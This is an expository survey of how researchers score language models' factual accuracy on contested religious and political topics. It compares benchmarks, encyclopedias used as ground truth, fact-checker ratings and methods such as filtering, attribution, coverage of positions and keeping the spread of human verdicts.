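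The four Sunni schools of law disagree about funeral prayers for someone whose body is elsewhere. All four know the story that Muhammad prayed in this way for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. The Maliki and Hanafi schools hold that this was a special privilege of the Prophet, so other Muslims have no such duty. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools consider the prayer prescribed because they see no evidence that the privilege was his alone. "The prayer is prescribed" is therefore correct for only two of the schools, and a test with one reference answer would mark a model wrong for accurately stating the position of the schools that disagree with that answer.

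GPT-4o, the most accurate of six models in English, gave fully correct answers to 46% of the English questions.

| School | Fully correct, English | Fully correct, Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 56% | 30% |
| Hanbali | 49% | 28% |
| Shafi'i | 41% | 29% |
| Maliki | 37% | 26% |

Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did best on Hanafi law because the web has more material about it. The answer key may also have contributed, because the researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected mistakes or omissions they noticed in several entries. Errors in the other schools' reference answers were therefore more likely to remain. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is much smaller in Arabic, where the reference answers have the same content.

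Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) argue that a test should assess reasoning within the method of each school of Islamic law, because different schools can validly reach different rulings from the same source. Their benchmark, *IslamicLegalBench*, covers seven schools, including three Shia ones, with 718 test items based on 38 legal texts. The best of nine models was correct 67.65% of the time, and six accepted more than 40% of the false premises put to them. A model can therefore do badly on a religious subject because it doesn't know what the texts contain, even when the test controls for disagreement between schools.

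Protestants have no equivalent of the encyclopedia that Atif and colleagues used. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's advice is faithful to the user's religion. It covers eight traditions, one of them secular, and judges the advice for each by that tradition's own texts. For Protestantism, the researchers compared the practical advice in the authoritative texts of seven Protestant traditions on the same everyday pastoral questions, and found it identical on 78% of them. They drew the test's 36 Protestant questions from this area of agreement and left out two questions on which mainline and evangelical Protestants split. This makes the answer key easier to defend, but the score doesn't measure how a model handles the questions that divide Protestants.

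*When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) keeps disputed questions but varies how it marks the answers. It separates the essentials of Christianity from differences between denominations and from matters left to each believer. Church government counts as a difference between denominations, as most Protestants would expect. But if the scenario concerns a Catholic, the model loses marks for presenting a defined dogma, such as the doctrine that bishops inherit their authority from the apostles, as a private opinion.

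Other tests apply one standard to everyone. For The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, seven Christian scholars graded seven models on common questions such as "Who is Jesus?" The standard was the Nicene Creed and historic Protestant confessions, according to Gloo's *Can We Trust AI with the Truth About Faith?* An accurate summary of what Latter-day Saints believe about Jesus would presumably lose marks. That is reasonable in a test of Protestant orthodoxy, but the score doesn't measure accuracy about religion in general.

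When asked whether Jesus rose from the dead, DeepSeek R1 answered that believers consider it a fact and many scholars think it highly probable, while Meta's Llama answered that the empirical evidence was limited. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since the first mostly reports opinions and the second assesses evidence. The G20 Interfaith Forum's slide deck *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026) classes two of the seven models as nudging users toward Christianity, two as nudging them away and three as giving pluralist answers.

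A tester can also avoid judging whether an answer is correct. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), an answer to an everyday ethical question gets full marks if it mentions any religion, religious practice or religious leader. This scoring method needs no ground truth about doctrine, but an answer that misrepresents a religion gets the same score as one that describes it correctly.

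### Fully supported and still one-sided

An answer made up of uncontested facts can still mislead. Suppose one model writes that ANC leaders helped found an armed wing in 1961, which bombed Pretoria in 1983 and killed 19 people. Another writes that the ANC began in 1912, relied on peaceful protest for decades and was still unarmed when the government banned it in 1960. A good encyclopedia would support every claim in both answers, so both would have a support rate of 100%, but they would give readers very different ideas of the ANC.

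Saeed and Razniewski studied this effect on a larger scale with LLMpedia, their collection of articles that models wrote from memory. They chose two contested topics, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, and one politically neutral topic, Ancient Babylon. Three models wrote about roughly 1,000 subjects per topic under each of three instructions, which told them to write as a neutral scientific, left-leaning or conservative author. This produced about 27,000 articles.

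They measured framing by counting words from 24 lists, each covering a theme such as exploitation or development. Left-leaning articles on Dutch colonization used 5.6 more words such as "plunder" and "dispossession" per 1,000 words of content than conservative articles, which used 2.3 more words about development. On civil rights, left-leaning articles gave more attention to grassroots organizers, and conservative ones focused on established institutions. The political differences on Ancient Babylon were not statistically significant.

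Across the three topics, 37 of 648 comparisons (about 6%) were significant. Even one false alarm would be unlikely, because Saeed and Razniewski divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Two further topics, quantum physics and the Japanese comic *One Piece*, produced only six significant differences in total, an average of three per topic compared with about 12 for the first three. The models seem to have changed their vocabulary mainly where the choice of words was political.

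Precision differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two personas for the same model and topic. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that a persona changes an article's content but not its accuracy. This is broadly fair, although 3.6 points isn't negligible when precision is so high. A fall from 98% to 94.4% would raise the share of checkable claims that Wikipedia contradicts from 2% to 5.6%.

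The scoring method also hides much of the difference. The judge is instructed to avoid opinions when it extracts claims, so many loaded phrases are never checked, and precision excludes disputed claims that Wikipedia doesn't settle. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that an article can be precise and still "editorially unbalanced".

Measuring recall could reveal some of these omissions, but only if the list of reference facts is balanced. Someone has to decide whether a short account of the ANC should include the Pretoria bombing, the peaceful protests or both.

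### Different facts for different users

A model can also select different facts depending on who is asking. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. They made each request 100 times, describing a different invented American user each time, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. A score of 1 means that the software found no difference in meaning between the answers.

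| Topic | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| US trade deficit | 0.925 |
| Crime rates of illegal immigrants | 0.877 |
| Health effects of genetically modified food | 0.872 |
| Causes of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict | 0.841 |
| Changes in abortion access | 0.839 |
| US housing costs | 0.821 |

Controversy doesn't explain this order very well. Immigrant crime is a partisan subject but ranked second of the 15 topics, while housing costs ranked last. Banyas and colleagues find no robust link between controversy and consistency, although elsewhere they describe politically sensitive topics as less stable. They suggest that sources matter more. The US government publishes standard monthly figures for the trade deficit, while housing costs vary by region, period and type of home, so many different figures can be correct.

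Technical failures also explain much of the Israeli–Palestinian result. Mistral Medium 3.1 failed to answer 48 of its 100 requests on this topic, and Mistral Saba failed to answer 19. These two models had by far the lowest scores, and without them the average rises from 0.841 to about 0.865, slightly above the average for all topics.

Some variation would occur even if the user stayed the same, so the researchers measured it by asking each model about genetically modified food 100 times with one fixed user. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different users varied more than answers to the same user. But this check covered only one topic, so it doesn't measure how much of the variation on housing or abortion came from the descriptions of users.

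An answer can be one-sided without being wrong, as with two answers about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. One, from a Qwen3 model, emphasized that Arab leaders had rejected the United Nations plan to partition the territory. Another emphasized that Jewish and Arab national movements both wanted self-determination in the same place. Banyas and colleagues consider both factually correct.

A high consistency score doesn't mean an answer is balanced, either. A model that gave every user the same one-sided account of the ANC would score close to 1.

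### Two encyclopedias as ground truth

If accurate accounts can differ this much, a tester's choice of encyclopedia matters more for a political movement than for a birth date. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's Grok model writes, using 17,790 pairs of articles drawn from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited pages. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026.

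About a third of the Grokipedia articles closely resemble their Wikipedia counterparts, and xAI's model rewrote the other 66% more extensively, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026). Articles on politics, geography, history, business and religion differed most. Grokipedia's articles were longer on average, at about 7,700 words to Wikipedia's 6,300, but had fewer references per 1,000 words, at 21 to Wikipedia's 35.

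Yasseri and Mohammadi measured political leaning by scoring each cited news outlet from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and averaging the scores for each article. Both encyclopedias relied mostly on left-leaning outlets, but Grokipedia's sources were further right on religion, history, and literature and art. The scores describe whole outlets in American political terms, so they don't show which encyclopedia is more accurate or whether a particular article is slanted.

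In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) examined nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,000 articles shortly after its launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice that xAI had adapted the text from Wikipedia. Pages on controversial topics and elected officials resembled Wikipedia less than other pages did. In a random sample, rewriting was concentrated in biographies and in articles on politics, society and history. A biography test could therefore give different results depending on which encyclopedia the tester uses.

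Among the articles without the notice, 11.7% cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the same articles on Wikipedia. This comparison partly measures whether Grokipedia follows Wikipedia's rules, but Triedman and Mantzarlis also found more low-quality sources when they used independent ratings. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, found Grokipedia prone to error where it departed from Wikipedia.

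The difference in sources persisted after the launch version. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) classified nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of articles collected in September 2026. Grokipedia relied less than Wikipedia on academic work and journalism, and more on user-generated content and publications from campaign groups and think tanks. Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites in 2025. The results may differ because one study classified individual citations and the other whole websites, or because Grokipedia had changed.

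Even so, the two encyclopedias don't often contradict each other. When Saeed and Razniewski checked Grokipedia's articles on 1,000 heavily edited subjects against Wikipedia, Wikipedia supported 79.1% of the claims, contradicted 1.8% and didn't settle the other 19.1%. A model that had learned its account of the ANC from Grokipedia could therefore have about a fifth of its claims marked as unsupported when tested against Wikipedia, even if it made hardly any identifiable errors.

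Using both encyclopedias wouldn't solve the problem. Grokipedia copied some of its pages from Wikipedia, even repeating a grammatical mistake in an article on an Indian power station, so agreement between the two on those pages isn't independent confirmation. Where they were written separately, they are more likely to differ on the subjects for which a tester would want a second opinion. And if xAI tested Grok against Grokipedia, it would be checking the model's answers against articles that a version of Grok had written.

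### Using a fact-checker's verdict

Professional fact-checkers offer another form of ground truth for political claims. PolitiFact rates statements on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan et al., 2025) tested whether 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 could reproduce these ratings for more than 6,000 statements.

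They used the macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the percentage of the model's uses of that rating that were correct) and recall (the percentage of statements with that rating that the model identified). Macro F1 is the average of these scores across the six ratings, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common rating.

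Without web search or other help, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning before answering didn't consistently help. Where scores rose, the average gain was 0.06, and one Gemini reasoning model scored 0.03 lower than its standard version. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help Google's Gemini models, which rarely cited pages. DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, chosen by software for their similarity to the statement. With nine summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90.

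DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the top six for 98% of the statements, so a model usually only had to find the matching statement and copy the rating. Web search has a similar problem, since GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. To test reasoning, the researchers would have to provide the evidence without the verdict.

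The ground truth is also a series of judgements by one organization, PolitiFact. Some are close to plain facts, such as its "True" rating for a congresswoman's statement that two government shutdowns had each cost the economy billions of dollars. Others require more interpretation, such as its "Mostly False" rating for former Vice President Mike Pence's statement that American abortion law is more aligned with China and North Korea than with Western European nations. To rate that statement, a checker has to decide which features of the laws to compare. If a model disagrees with PolitiFact, it could be wrong about the laws, or its answer could rest on a different comparison.

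PolitiFact's scale has one advantage over a support rate, because its ratings take omissions into account. PolitiFact rates a statement "Half True" if it is partially accurate but leaves out important details. A fact-checker could therefore mark down an account of the ANC that mentioned only its bombings, even if every claim in it was true. But the fact-checker would first have to decide which missing details were important, and the ANC's supporters and critics might well disagree about that too.

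## How to score answers when sources disagree

Fact-checkers such as PolitiFact use their own judgement to settle contested claims. Researchers who score thousands of model answers usually want a rule instead. They have tried leaving out contested claims, rewording them as reports of who holds which view, scoring whether an answer presents the main positions, and recording how human readers are divided.

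### Leaving contested claims out

The simplest rule is to count only claims that evidence could settle. Song and colleagues apply this rule in VERISCORE, where they instruct a model to split an answer into claims and keep only those that describe a single event or state, with the details a reader needs to identify it. For example, the model should keep the claim that NVIDIA was founded in California in 1993 but drop a comparison between a plant pigment and a superhero's cape. Three people compared the resulting lists with those of SAFE, an earlier method that extracts every claim, and preferred VERISCORE's in 93% of cases. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VERISCORE as its main measure of accuracy, now run with GPT-5.

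The filter keeps more claims from some kinds of writing than from others. GPT-4's biographies had 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence, its answers to questions from a history forum had 1.90, and its short stories had 0.03.

VERISCORE filters out opinions and figures of speech, but some contested claims get through. One example is the claim that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a changing world. Google's results did not support it, so VERISCORE counted it as a failure, as it would an invented date. It also counts a claim as a failure when some search results support it and others conflict with it. A contested claim can therefore be left out of the test or lower the score, depending on how the model phrased it.

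*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* describes Claimify, a Microsoft method that extracts a claim from a sentence only when it has high confidence in its interpretation of that sentence. This should make the verdicts more reliable, but it also means that an ambiguous sentence has no effect on the score, however misleading it is.

A tester can also filter out disputed claims earlier, by telling the model in the prompt to omit them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, told GPT-4o to leave out any "controversial, disputable, or inaccurate factual claims". This was sensible for their experiment, which tested whether longer answers are less accurate. The share of supported claims in biographies, checked against Wikipedia and then Google results, fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500.

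GPT-4o also described 140 subjects other than people, including world religions, international law and the 1976 Soweto uprising against apartheid. The support rate was 98.1% for short descriptions and 96.9% for long ones. The prompt told GPT-4o to avoid the disputed parts, so these figures do not show that it is almost always right about religion and politics. The researchers did not run the test without that instruction, so nobody knows how much it raised the score.

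Suppose a model makes 20 claims about a religious movement. Fourteen are settled, and the evidence source supports 12 of them. The other six are contested, and the source supports one. The support rate is 13/20, or 65%. If a filter removes the contested claims, the rate rises to 12/14, or 86%, although the model's answer is the same. To avoid misleading readers, the tester can also publish the share of claims that the filter kept, here 70%. When the prompt does the filtering, the tester can't calculate this share because the model never writes the missing claims.

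Such a prompt does not remove every dispute. Zhao, Liu and colleagues had three people with full web access check 786 claims from biographies, which the models seem to have written under the same instruction. The three disagreed on 101 claims. The researchers reviewed 50 of these disagreements and found that 24% came from mistakes. In the rest, the claim was subjective or ambiguous, or the verdict depended on how strict the checker was. One such claim was that the pharaoh Ramesses III established the stability of Egypt. He defended the country against invaders, but its economy was under strain. If the reviewed cases are typical, about one claim in ten was debatable (101/786 × 76%).

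### Reporting who holds a view

A model can make a contested claim checkable by attributing it to someone. People disagree about whether "The ANC was a terrorist organization" is true, but a record of the British prime minister's press conference confirms that "Margaret Thatcher called the ANC a typical terrorist organization in 1987." A scorer using an encyclopedia that quotes Thatcher but avoids the label itself would mark the first claim unverifiable and the second supported.

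This makes the claim checkable, but the model still has to choose whom to cite. Suppose two models each write three attributed claims about the ANC:

| First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|
| Thatcher called the ANC a typical terrorist organization | The UN General Assembly declared in 1973 that liberation movements such as the ANC represented most South Africans |
| A US Defense Department report in the late 1980s listed it among terrorist groups | The Nobel committee gave its peace prize for 1960 to Albert Luthuli, the ANC's president |
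| South Africa's government called its members terrorists | Nelson Mandela said that the ANC took up arms only after peaceful protest had failed |

All six reports are accurate, but the two answers give opposite impressions of how the world saw the ANC. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* argues more generally that correct answers can still narrow what users learn if they keep repeating one framing where several are valid.

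To catch this, testers have to check who is missing as well as whether each quotation is right. They can use the standard in Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors should cover views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. Applying this standard takes judgement, but they can at least look up how often historians defend each view.

Attribution can also make a false claim seem credible. Some people have said Barack Obama was born in Kenya, so an answer that reports this without adding that he was born in Hawaii would contain no false statement. A test that rewards attribution therefore needs a separate check that the claim is really in dispute.

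The scoring software can also drop an attribution when it splits the answer into claims. In LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski tell the claim-extraction model to avoid hedging and opinion, so it may skip a sentence that reports two views.

Judge models also give different verdicts on whether a cited page supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports fairly good agreement among six of them, with an average kappa of 0.67 on factual support. A person settled the 378 cases on which the judges differed. On factual support, the best judge matched the person's verdict in 67% of these cases and the worst in 43%. Attributed claims about a contested subject may well be among the harder ones to judge, because a page can quote a view without endorsing it.

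### Scoring the range of positions

A tester can instead score the whole answer on how well it presents a dispute. In *DEBATEQA*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,941 debatable questions, such as whether birth order influences personality. For each, they retrieved three to five documents from websites they considered trustworthy. GPT-4 extracted the points of view in these documents and expanded each into a short explanation, which the researchers call a partial answer. Three people checked the results.

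The test has two scores. One is the share of answers that acknowledge a debate, as judged by a language model. The other measures how much of the partial answers a reader could reconstruct from the model's answer:

score = Σ PPL(partial answer i | model's answer), summed over the partial answers to the question

Perplexity (PPL) is low when a language model predicts a text well. The tester gives a small model the answer under test, then measures the model's perplexity on each partial answer. A lower score is better because a partial answer is easier to predict when the answer under test already contains the same point of view.

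Xu and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Average length in tokens | Coverage score (lower is better) | Acknowledged a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 434 | 3.07 | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 395 | 3.12 | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 252 | 4.09 | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 199 | 4.63 | 85.6% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 72 | 6.56 | 79.2% |

Most models treated the questions as debatable, but they differed more in how many views they covered. Length probably explains much of the difference, since the five models that wrote the longest answers, out of 12, also had the five best coverage scores. The coverage score correlates well with human rankings of answers (0.825), but people may also favor longer answers. When the prompt mentioned the debate and asked for detail, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coverage score improved from 4.63 to 2.35 (lower is better), so its low rank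 reflects its default behavior more than its ability.

A stricter test uses contradictions that Wikipedia's editors have flagged. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024), in *WikiContradict*, checked 261 of these flags and confirmed 130. They used the confirmed contradictions to write 253 questions, each with two conflicting passages. In one, the passages differ on whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. A correct answer has to give both numbers, point out the conflict and show no preference. An answer with only one number is scored as partially correct.

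They scored five models by hand on 48 of the questions. Given both passages, the best model, Llama 3 70B, was fully correct 10.4% of the time. When prompted to watch for contradictions, it reached 43.8%, while GPT-4 rose only from 6.3% to 10.4%. Llama did much better when the contradiction was obvious (60.0%) than when it had to be inferred (17.6%), for instance by subtracting the number of deaths in a shipwreck from the number of people on board.

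These results are two years old, and current models would probably do much better, but newer tests still find weaknesses. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* (Fane and Surdeanu) tested four models on 1,139 claims that Wikidata records as disputed. None acknowledged the disputes reliably, and letting the models reason before answering hurt more than it helped. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer 1,094 questions from memory, using questions built from web documents that disagree. It reports that models often don't retain the different accounts.

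The rule against showing a preference works when the sources are equally credible, but it can penalize good judgement. A model that worked out which of Wikipedia's two ages for the architect Lúcio Costa is right would score lower than one that gave both without choosing.

The questions in *Blind Men and the Elephant* show how easily an automatic search for disagreement produces false balance. One question is about Obama's place of birth, with Honolulu and Mombasa as the two accepted accounts. In another, nine years and 33 years count as conflicting reports of O. J. Simpson's prison sentence, which was nine to 33 years. Some disagreements in the set are genuine, such as those over the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic, but on the others a model can lose marks for a correct answer.

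Better rules for what counts as a conflict would remove some of these cases. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) doesn't count differences in wording or detail as conflicts. Under its grading rule, a model that searches the web loses marks only if its sources clearly contradict each other and it blends them into one conclusion without mentioning the contradiction. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) looks for disputes in Wikipedia's edit history, where one editor has changed a word and another has changed it back. It drops edits by anonymous users to filter out vandalism. Neither rule would exclude the question about Obama, since the sources do contradict each other and registered editors can disagree over a false claim.

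Xu and colleagues warn that listing many views on climate change could make readers think they are all equally valid, and that a test of whether models acknowledge debate could reward them for presenting settled facts as open questions. Their own example of the method is the question of how crop circles form, and it includes the view that extraterrestrials made them.

Someone also has to decide which positions belong on the list. Xu and colleagues trusted mostly the websites of governments, universities and other organizations, and they acknowledge that this may leave out marginalized and non-Western views. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) instead uses ordinary people's arguments, combining the organized pro and con lists of the debate site Kialo with the more varied language of Reddit. This widens the range of opinion but gives less assurance that evidence supports each position.

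### Keeping the spread of verdicts

The methods so far all produce one answer key, but a tester can also ask several people about each claim and keep all their verdicts. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued for this in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), after studying how people label medical text. They found that disagreement often shows that a sentence is ambiguous, and called the belief in a single correct label a myth. Barbara Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), now the main statement of the approach in language research, argues that researchers should preserve such variation when they build datasets and when they train and evaluate models.

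Applied to a biography test, this would replace the yes-or-no verdict in the support rate with a proportion:

score = (1 / number of claims) × Σ p_a, summed over every claim a

Here p_a is the share of readers who accept claim a. If seven of ten readers accept the claim that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor, that claim counts as 0.7 instead of 1. The tester also has to publish the proportion for each claim, because the average alone doesn't distinguish a model that is wrong half the time from one that writes about disputed matters. An answer with one claim that everyone accepts and one that everyone rejects scores 50%, and so does an answer with two claims that split readers evenly.

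*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) shows how a majority vote can hide disagreement. The study had models retell real events through an assigned narrator, and judge models decided whether each retelling distorted the facts and whether the narrator's viewpoint warranted the distortion. Three of the researchers then relabelled 50 cases on which the judges had split. In the 32 cases where the judges had disagreed about whether there was a distortion, the researchers were unanimous on 13 (kappa 0.38). In the 18 where the judges had disagreed about whether it was warranted, the researchers were unanimous on two, and their agreement was no better than chance (kappa −0.07). These cases were deliberately hard. Overall, the researchers were unanimous on 15, split two to one on 27 and tied on eight. A majority vote would have treated the two-to-one decisions the same as the unanimous ones.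 The researchers instead released a test set of 911 contested judgements.

Using several judge models is cheaper than asking people. Lenz Research asked five leading models for verdicts on 997 claims. They were unanimous on about half of the claims with a definite verdict but only about a tenth of those with an intermediate one. Disagreement among models could therefore help a tester find contested claims. But the models can't replace human readers, because they learn from much of the same text and their agreement may reflect a shared bias. Their stated confidence doesn't help either, because they rated it 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of answers.

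The main objection to keeping every verdict is that it counts errors as opinions, such as when three of ten readers misread a page and reject a correct birth date. A popular falsehood would also earn partial credit. The objection has some force, because mistakes caused about a fifth to a quarter of the disagreements that researchers reviewed in two biography studies.

But a single label can hide errors too. In *DeepFact* (2026), an automatic checker disagreed with the answer key of an existing benchmark on 36 of 200 claims. The researchers reviewed these disagreements by hand and concluded that 32 probably came from problems with the key, such as ambiguous claims or labels that didn't fit the evidence.

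Plank replies that variation and error are different, and that researchers should try to separate them. *VariErr NLI* (2024), by Plank and three colleagues, proposes a method in which annotators explain each label they give and later judge whether the explanations, including their own, make sense. A label counts as an error if the annotator rejects their own earlier reasoning, and as variation if they stand by it.

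This should catch slips, but it would not catch sincere mistakes. For factual claims, a tester could show everyone the same evidence and ask again as a second check. A disagreement about a birth date should mostly disappear once people have seen the birth register, while one about the word "cult" probably won't.

It also helps to separate disagreements about what a word means from disagreements about what happened. *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements* (2025) had nine models check 250 statements from Wikidata against Wikipedia summaries. On average, the models wrongly rejected 24.6% of the statements. Disagreements about word meaning affected 9.7% of the statements, or about two in five of those rejected. Counting every rejection as a factual error would be misleading.

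Recording how readers' judgments differ is expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have a biography checked, so having ten readers check it would cost about $40. Even ten readers give only a rough estimate. If seven accept a claim, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar readers who would accept it runs from about 35% to 93%.

### A birth date and a church

The four approaches give very different results for a disputed birth date and a disputed religious label. The birth date is William Shakespeare's. No record of his birth survives, but the parish register shows he was baptized on 26 April 1564, and tradition puts his birth on 23 April. The religious label is "Christian" as applied to Latter-day Saints, who consider themselves Christians, though many other Christians disagree.

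| Approach | Shakespeare was born on 23 April 1564 | Latter-day Saints are Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the claim out | Loses little, since the test can still check the baptism | Loses a question that matters to many readers |
| Report who holds the view | "By tradition, 23 April" is accurate and easy to check | Accurate even if the model cites only one side |
| Score the range of positions | Works if the key accepts that the date is unknown | Works if the key includes each side's reasons |
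| Keep the spread of verdicts | Mostly measures who knows about the register | Shows a real division, but depends on who takes part |

Attribution is the best way to score answers about Shakespeare's birth date. A good answer gives his baptism on 26 April as a fact and his birth on 23 April as a tradition, and a tester can check both against ordinary reference works. Listing rival dates works less well. One question in *Blind Men and the Elephant* offers 23 and 26 April as competing birth dates, although 26 April is the date of the baptism. A survey of readers would not help, because those who chose a date would have no better evidence than those who said it was unknown.

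Scoring the range of positions works better for the religious claim. An answer should give each side's reasons, including the dispute over the Nicene Creed. Attribution is also useful here, because the tester can check each reason as a report of what that side believes. But they need the list of positions to see whether the model left one side out.

The spread of verdicts can be more informative if the tester reports each group separately. In Pew Research Center surveys from 2011, 97% of American Mormons said their religion was Christian, compared with about half of other American adults. A panel of mostly Latter-day Saints would make the claim look settled, while a panel drawn from the general public would make it look evenly disputed. A single average would hide that the disagreement is mainly between the church's members and everyone else.
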